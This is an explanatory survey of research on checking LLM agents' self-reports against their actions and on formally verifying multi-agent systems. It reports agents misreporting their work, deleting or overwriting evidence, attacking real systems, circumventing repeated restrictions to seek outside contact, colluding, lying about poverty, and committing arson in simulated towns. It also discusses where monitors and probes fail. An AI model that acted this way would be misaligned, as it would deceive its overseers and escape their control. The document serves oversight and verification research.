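Agents are most reliable about what they are about to do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had LLM agents play poker and state each decision on a marked line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When a simple program extracted the decision from the agents' free text instead, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22 to 26 per cent. The program often misidentified the decision because the agents discussed several options before choosing one. Some reports of agents contradicting themselves may therefore reflect poor measurement.

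The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the chance it needed at 16.7 per cent. It had just written that it should raise if the difference was more than 5 points, but it only called. Mistakes like this made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5 per cent of them were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

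An agent's statements about what it would do in some other situation are much weaker evidence of its behaviour. In the pricing market, Tran and Yu found mentions of price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16 per cent of those from agents running open-weight models, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when its rival cut its price. In the simulated stock market, traders running Qwen3-8B, which could send one message per period, proposed acting together 79 to 84 per cent of the time. None of them made threats or reacted when another trader stopped cooperating. These results are compatible with the poker study, because a poker player has to act on its statement at once, while a firm may never face the price cut it writes about.

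Agents can also misreport what they have already done. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents with planted code that ran in place of a software module they meant to use. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The files left at the end were no more reliable, because an agent running GPT-5.6-luna deleted the evidence in one trial and overwrote it in another.

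In a group, a false report can become another agent's input. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with lasting memories, email and a chat server. One of them, Ash, reported that it had deleted a secret, but the data could still be recovered. Any human or AI that relied on the report would have wrongly believed the data was gone.

### Whether the written reasons came first

Agents' accounts of why they changed their minds are especially hard to verify. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer questions, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. For comparison, they also had each copy reconsider its answer the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. In cases where an agent had changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point before it had written any new reasoning and made it choose immediately.

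| Model | Final answer already chosen, after reading others | Final answer already chosen, without others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the answer changes that followed a debate, the agent had apparently settled on the new answer before writing the argument for it. For Qwen, adding neutral filler text before the choice made little difference. Adding reasoning about another question shrank the gap between the conditions from 43 to 4.6 percentage points, so the early choice could still be disturbed. The test requires software that can cut an answer short and read the model's scores for each option, but it does not require the weights.

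A transcript cannot show which argument persuaded an agent, or whether any did. Batra and colleagues learned more by changing the messages. Other agents' reasoning influenced an agent more than their answers alone, and a stated record of being right influenced it more than a professional title. The same text had a different effect when the prompt attributed it to the agent itself rather than to another agent.

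### Checking a statement against behaviour

To check an agent's statement about a past action, the investigator needs a log that the agent cannot edit. For a statement about an immediate decision, it is best to have the agent give its choice in a fixed format, as in the poker study, so that no one has to guess what it meant.

An investigator can check an agent's statements about its future actions by asking for a forecast and then letting the agent act. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) did this with the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. It compared agents' forecasts of their own choices with what they did over several rounds against partners with fixed styles of play. Such a comparison needs a baseline, because an agent that trusts its partner in 90 per cent of rounds can forecast "I will trust" every time and be right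 90 per cent of the time without any self-knowledge. If the statement concerns a rare event, the investigator has to make the event happen, as with the forced price cuts.

Investigators can also test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of security exercises in which a configuration error gave Claude models access to real computer systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If that was why it attacked, clear evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it. Clearer evidence did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. The test does not show whether the stated reason was the real one, because Claude may still have believed it was in a simulation despite the evidence.

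Using another language model to judge the behaviour also risks making agents' self-descriptions seem more accurate than they are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with how they behaved. On a trait close to helpfulness, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of the behaviour, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour.

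### What looking inside can add

Pierucci and colleagues argue for examining the models themselves. They say a monitor may correctly label what a group is doing but give a weak account of the internal processes behind it. Messages with different meanings may put the receiving agent in a similar internal state, and similar messages may have different effects. They also suggest that models may use distinctions that people have no concept for. Their examples are hypothetical, so this part of the argument is a research programme and not yet a finding, but the more modest point about messages does not depend on it.

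An agent's activations can contain information that its statements leave out, and *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. Ni and Zou asked models questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model went along with them, the researchers searched its activations for "Spain", the link between the landmark and the capital, which no agent had mentioned. They used a tool that translates activations into the words a model is poised to say, and checked whether the link was among the top hundred. It appeared there more often than an unrelated link by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, and by 22 and 24 points in two other models, but by only 3 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

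Some agents that joined the majority had therefore still worked out part of the correct answer. When the researchers pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards the missing link, the model returned to its original answer in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they pushed towards an unrelated link. The same push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low reading is weak evidence, because Llama's rose from 3 to 25 points when the researchers hid its own earlier answer from it. In the first round of free debates, counting the hidden answers was no more accurate than counting the stated ones in any of the four models.

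Mohsin and Rahman show that internal evidence can mislead just as a log can. Earlier researchers had trained *probes*, small programs that classify a model's activations, to tell colluding agents from honest ones. The probes seemed almost perfect, but every colluder in the tests had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. They then measured the chance that a probe would score a random colluder higher than a random refuser, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a published probe, the chance was 0.46. For their own best probe it was 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the agents' input, so the probe had mostly detected the instruction. A probe trained on agents that had chosen freely whether to collude did better, at 0.73.

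Inspecting agents' internals may be most useful when the agents don't communicate in human language. Agents trained by reinforcement learning sometimes exchange signals that only they can use. Poupart and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' internal states to find signals with similar meanings and to group agents that play similar roles. They cite earlier work that used internal similarities to decide which agents should share parameters, but most of their suggestions are still untested. Someone without access to the internals could also group agents by role by giving them the same situations and comparing their responses, but this would miss roles that appear only in situations nobody tried.

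### When outside evidence is enough

Outside evidence is enough when the rival explanations predict different results in an experiment the investigator can run. Forced price cuts distinguished Tran and Yu's two pairs of agents, which charged the same prices for different reasons. Outside evidence is also enough when the remedy would be the same whichever explanation is right. The company in the example can make Checker open the supplier's page without knowing what happened inside Scout.

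Behavioural evidence falls short when two mechanisms give the same results in every test but would differ elsewhere. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do. But people adjusted to how their partners behaved, and the agents showed little sign of doing so. The final compromises alone would not reveal this difference, yet a partner who never gave way would probably get much more out of the agents than out of people. The agents' own statements would not have revealed it either, because how they assigned responsibility had little to do with how they compromised.

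Even when researchers force an agent to deviate, a rival's response can have more than one explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a rival may respond to a price cut, make it unprofitable and return to the high price without following a strategy of reward and punishment. To be certain which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare each firm's strategy with every alternative. If firms remember only the last pair of prices, each has 16 possible strategies when it can choose between two prices and about 10²⁶⁴ when it can choose among fifteen.

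Sampling helps only with situations like those in the sample. Suppose one Checker always opens the source, another skips it when a file says "urgent", and the two behave the same on 300 randomly chosen files. They could still differ on up to about 1 per cent of such files, because 300 tests would miss a difference that common about 5 per cent of the time. If the sample was drawn from files that never say "urgent", the tests provide no evidence about files that do.

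Activations might expose such a difference before it affects behaviour. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights without instructing them to collude, then used probes on the activations to identify those agents almost perfectly (a score of 0.995). The probes worked even on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. However, the probes may have detected some other trace of the training, so an investigator who found such a signal in a real system would still have to test the agents' behaviour in a copy of that system.

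## Verifying a system rather than a model

After an investigator explains a failure and the operator changes an agent, a message or a rule, somebody has to check that the group now does what it should. *Verification* means comparing a system with a precise requirement. For a group of agents, the requirement has to be about a measure of the whole group, because every agent can pass its own tests while the group still fails.

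### Writing the requirement

"Agents must not spread false beliefs" is too vague to check. A version that someone could check is: "With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the share of agents holding a false belief stays below 10 per cent for 1,000 steps." It gives a group measure, a limit, a period and a probability. In the notation of verification tools, it becomes

P≥0.99 [ G≤1000 (share < 0.10) ]

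*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"). F suits requirements such as "the false belief eventually disappears". A *safety* requirement is that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* requirement is that something good eventually happens.

The probability has to apply to the whole period. Suppose a group that is still below the limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it at each step. The chance that it crosses at some point in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, so the group fails the requirement.

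Requirements on single agents cannot replace a requirement on the group. Suppose tests show that each of 1,000 agents holds a false belief 5 per cent of the time. If the agents are independent, the share of the group holding the belief stays close to 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If they all read the same feed and accept or reject the belief together, all 1,000 hold it 5 per cent of the time and none hold it the rest of the time. Tests of single agents give the same result in both cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the system. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that a robot team may need its own verification even when engineers have verified each robot.

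### Checking every possible run

In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If a requirement can fail, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the failure.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) checked a set of rules meant to keep a robot swarm together. Each robot moves forward, turns back if it loses contact with another and has too few contacts left, and turns in a random direction when it regains contact. The requirement was that all the robots are eventually connected. With three robots on a five-by-five grid, the model checker found a run in which every robot follows its rules, but all three end up moving south in an endless loop with one permanently out of range.

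The method's main limit is the number of states. On an eight-by-eight grid, each robot has 64 possible positions, four directions and two modes of motion, which makes 512 states. Three robots have 512³ joint states, or about 134 million, and a fourth would raise the number to about 69 billion. This growth is known as *state explosion*. Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states to about 1.1 million by describing the robots' positions relative to one of them, since moving or turning the whole swarm makes no relevant difference. On a six-by-six grid, this cut the time for one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

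A proof of this kind applies to the model, and to the real swarm only as far as the model is accurate. When Antuña and colleagues wrote their own version of the rules, with explicit collision avoidance, they got different verification results.

An LLM agent's state includes everything in its prompt. Even prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 have 10³⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can check such agents exhaustively without replacing them with something much simpler, such as the response curve. The copies in the k-and-z experiment had no memory, so a simplified model of fifty copies needs only 51 states, one for each possible number of supporters of k. A model checker could use the measured curve to calculate that group's exact chance of reaching agreement.

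### Counting robots instead of following them

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the same kind of simplification for robots that search for food, grab it, carry it home and rest, recording only how many robots were doing each activity. With five possible activities, 100 robots have about 10⁷⁰ joint states, even without the timers that limit each activity. PRISM, the model checker they used, can handle about 10¹⁰. Counting the robots in each activity leaves about 4.6 million combinations. They required, among other things, that at least ten robots always be searching after the first 2,000 seconds, and PRISM calculated a probability of 0.99 that this would hold.

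The 0.99 figure is hard to interpret. Konur and colleagues replaced each robot's probabilities with averages, rounded to whole robots, which removes most of the randomness from the model. They also let the swarm size and another setting vary. The figure therefore seems to describe the share of combinations of settings that work, more than the risk to any particular swarm. They take the result to mean that enough robots are searching at almost all times, which is a weaker requirement than the number of searching robots never falling below ten.

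Counting states does not give a probability either. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), PRISM found 14 states with a robot in the "red" safety zone, about 7 per cent of the total. This does not mean a robot is there 7 per cent of the time, because some states occur far more often than others.

For LLM agents, this work has barely started. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, included no study that applied PRISM-style probabilistic checking to agents' plans, though it suggests requirements such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". It also mentions AgentGuard, which learns a model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs, including the probability that each action leads to each result, and checks that model as it goes. A model learned this way cannot give a reliable probability for an action the agent has not yet taken.

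### Sampling runs

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability from a sample of runs. The checker only has to start the system, advance it and read the group measure, so it works with any simulator and needs no access to weights.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt) applies both exhaustive checking and sampling to a swarm of small flying vehicles looking for a person in a disaster area. Exhaustive checking worked for five to seven vehicles but ran into state explosion at eight, while sampling between 500 and 4,000 runs gave results for up to twenty. With five vehicles, the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 98 per cent at one nearby location to 4 per cent at a distant one. A swarm could therefore meet a requirement on the average chance and still almost never reach some places.

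Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 44 per cent more runs, but halving the error takes four times as many. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, although it affects how long each run takes.

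Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, show what this means when a language model is involved. They simulated Schelling's segregation model and let an LLM decide which neighbours were similar to one of the agents. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the LLM and 8,917 seconds with it, or about 446 seconds each. At that speed, the bound would require:

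| Largest error, at 95% confidence | Runs | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 23 hours |
| 0.05 | 738 | 3.8 days |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 95 days |
| 0.001 | about 1.8 million | 26 years |

Blando and colleagues needed only twenty runs for an error of about 0.05, because their software uses the variation it observes and these runs varied little. Hoeffding's bound requires more runs because it allows for the worst case.

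The researchers found that the LLM agent did not change the share of satisfied agents. However, the grid held about 320 agents, so the LLM agent's own satisfaction could shift that share by only 0.3 percentage points. They had also chosen a model that passed tests of the sorting task, after two smaller models gave wrong answers or got stuck. The result shows that the method works with an LLM inside the simulation, but it is weak evidence about groups made up of LLM agents.

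Fewer runs are enough when the question is only whether failures are rare. As with Checker's 300 files, an operator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that failures happen less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one.

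### Rare failures

Air-traffic researchers reduce that number by starting each simulated run in a dangerous situation. In one project, they modelled an airport runway with two pilots, a controller, an alarm system and two aircraft. Every run began with one aircraft taxiing across the runway by mistake while the other was taking off. The overall risk is then

P(collision) = P(mistaken crossing) × P(collision after a mistaken crossing)

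The researchers simulated a million mistaken crossings for each of sixteen combinations of who was watching and whether the alarm worked. With everyone watching and the alarm working, the million runs produced about 170 collisions to study. If one crossing in 100,000 were mistaken (an invented figure), simulating ordinary crossings would take almost 600 million runs to produce one collision.

Switching off the controller's alarm raised the risk by a factor of only 1.1, because the alarm usually came too late for the taxiing pilot to stop. Earlier studies of the same operation, including simulations with real people, had not shown how little the alarm helped. But when neither the controller nor the pilot taking off was watching, switching off the alarm raised the risk 46-fold. When the taxiing pilot was not watching, the risk was at least 60 times the normal level whatever the others did.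 These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly pilots and controllers notice things and react.

Even if a group of AI agents has no single dangerous starting point, an investigator can estimate the probability of failure in stages. Suppose 1 run in 20 reaches the point where 4 per cent of agents hold a false belief. The investigator saves those runs at that point and restarts many copies with fresh randomness. If 1 in 20 of these copies reaches 7 per cent, and 1 in 20 of the next set reaches the failure level of 10 per cent, the overall probability of failure is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, this takes 3,000 partial runs, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. Like forced deviations, the method requires a system that investigators can save and copy.

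### Monitoring the running system

A *run-time monitor* checks a requirement while the system is in use. It can catch problems that nobody simulated, but measuring the group introduces errors. Suppose the requirement is that less than 10 per cent of a very large population hold a false belief, and the true share is 5 per cent. If the monitor questions 100 random agents at each step, it will by chance find at least ten who hold the belief, and give a false alarm, in about 28 of every 1,000 steps.

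Monitors that judge what agents write make other mistakes. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues confirmed only 5 of the 16 deceptions that their classifier reported in the Gemini town, and 8 of the others concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, yet the records of all five towns contain only two completed deals. A monitor that counted offers would have greatly overstated how much vote-buying took place, although an operator might still want to know about the offers.

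Some monitors are designed to warn before the limit is crossed. The magnet model shows why this might work. When β is below 1, a chance majority shrinks at a rate of 1 − β per round. As β approaches 1, where majorities start to sustain themselves, chance majorities shrink more slowly and the group's average opinion varies more. For N agents, the standard deviation of that average is about 1/√(N(1 − β)).

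| Majority force β | Rounds for a majority to shrink by about two-thirds | Standard deviation of average opinion, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.14 |

These signs can raise false alarms, and they can also miss a real tipping point. If half of the members leave a group with β = 0.8, the standard deviation rises from 0.071 to 0.10, just as it would if β had risen to 0.9. Slower recovery is better evidence because it does not depend on group size in this model. A group can also tip without warning if somebody rewrites every agent's prompt at once, or if a random fluctuation pushes the group out of a metastable state.

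Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when tipping is rare. Suppose a group tips in one week out of 1,000, and a monitor warns of 90 per cent of these events but also gives an alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. Such an alarm can justify investigating the system but not shutting it down.

Akkil and colleagues consider early warning a promising target because their towns diverged within the first week. But two of the towns had already died out by the end of that week, so their first-week data included the outcome to be predicted. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so a forecast that extended the early trend would have been wrong. To test early warning properly, researchers would need to fix a forecasting rule in advance and apply it to new runs.

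### Contracts between components

Another approach is to derive the system's behaviour from guarantees about its parts. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent whose contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit. If the policy service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can satisfy its contract and still pay out too much.

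*Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool, covering what must be true of its inputs before a call and of its results afterwards. It also allows rules about the whole sequence of actions, such as that an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation.

Contracts that depend on one another can all be kept while the system still produces errors. Suppose two agents each promise to send correct figures as long as the other does. They could exchange wrong figures forever without either breaking its promise. This can't happen if the starting figures are correct and each agent keeps a promise that its next figure will be correct provided all earlier ones were. Then neither agent can be the first to introduce an error.

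The behaviour of LLM agents cannot be guaranteed with certainty, so some researchers use probabilistic contracts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes one such system, Agent Behavioral Contracts, in which a contract holds with at least a stated probability over a stated number of steps. These guarantees weaken quickly as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents keeps its contract with 99 per cent probability, the chance that all ten do is at least 90 per cent, but for a hundred agents the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero.

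The same paper reports that Agent Behavioral Contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that systems without contracts missed. Contracts therefore make more violations visible, but the comparison does not establish whether all the detections were correct or whether the system became safer. The paper also describes AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces as an agent works. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 per cent of tests with programming agents.

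### What weakens a guarantee

All the sampling results above assume that the runs are independent and resemble those of the system in use. Suppose an operator makes 30 runs on each of ten days, and the day's news makes all 30 succeed or fail together. The operator then has ten independent observations instead of 300. Ten days without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

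A new version of the model may respond differently, so 300 successful runs with the old version do not put an upper bound on the new version's failure rate. An operator can keep using a fixed version or repeat the tests after each update. At the speed Blando and colleagues measured, 300 runs would take 37 hours.

Changes in membership multiply the testing required. Ten places filled from four models allow 286 different mixtures, and testing each one 300 times would take 85,800 runs. Akkil and colleagues recommend testing representative mixtures. This is more practical, but it requires the operator to know which agents are likely to join, and the operator of an open platform may not know that.

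Agents that learn or look for ways around restrictions cause a deeper problem, because the tests can change what the agents do next. The Claude agents, for example, kept pursuing outside contact through four rounds of restrictions. A random sample of earlier runs may contain none of the methods that agents will try after a new rule blocks the old ones.

Results from small groups often do not apply to large ones. For some robot algorithms, researchers have found a *cut-off*, a swarm size at which a check also covers every larger swarm. Antuña and colleagues cite such a result for the rules they studied. Researchers can't assume a cut-off for groups of LLM agents without proof, since some models respond differently to longer lists and a group can gain or lose the ability to agree as it grows.

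### Rules that agents cannot break

After the first Emergence World study, Satya Nitta called for a safety layer that would verify the environment in which the agents act, an approach that Verdict reports under the name "neuroformal". Akkil and colleagues describe one part of it, the *affordance gate*, which is code that sits between an agent and a tool and allows a call only if certain conditions hold. The gate blocks a forbidden call whatever the model writes, even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt.

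The towns already had simple gates, such as one that let agents vote only at the town hall. But every agent also had a working tool for arson, and only written rules prohibited its use. A gate that always blocked this tool would have prevented all 111 arsons that Verdict reports in the Gemini town. This guarantee does not depend on how any model behaves, so it would still hold after model updates or when new members joined. But it requires the gate's code to be correct and to cover every route to the same result. Agents in the towns could run their own code and add new tools by vote, so gates on the original tools alone might not have been enough.

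Gates can also check that an action had its intended effect. In the mixed town, the record marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival. A condition requiring the list of residents to include the new agent would have caught the error at once.

Other failures in the towns are harder to prevent this way. The false claims of poverty in Claude's town were ordinary messages, which agents were free to send. A designer who expected this lie could have the system attach the sender's real balance to every request for credits, but could not list every possible lie in advance. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they did too little, which a gate cannot prevent because it can only block actions.

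The same limit applies to harm from many permitted actions. A gate can enforce a spending limit for the whole group if it keeps a running total. It could also cap prices, but someone would have to decide which price is too high. To keep the share of agents that hold a false belief below 10 per cent, it would have to estimate what the agents believe, and errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee.

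Akkil and colleagues argue for gates by citing published proofs that training and filtering cannot make a general-purpose model completely safe. Those proofs are a reason not to rely on the model alone, but they do not show that a verified environment would be enough. Akkil and colleagues present gates as one of four layers of protection, along with training, oversight of the population and outside monitoring. To measure how much gates add, researchers could run the same town many times with and without them. They would need to count deceptions and deaths as well as arsons, because agents that cannot burn buildings may find other ways to harm one another.
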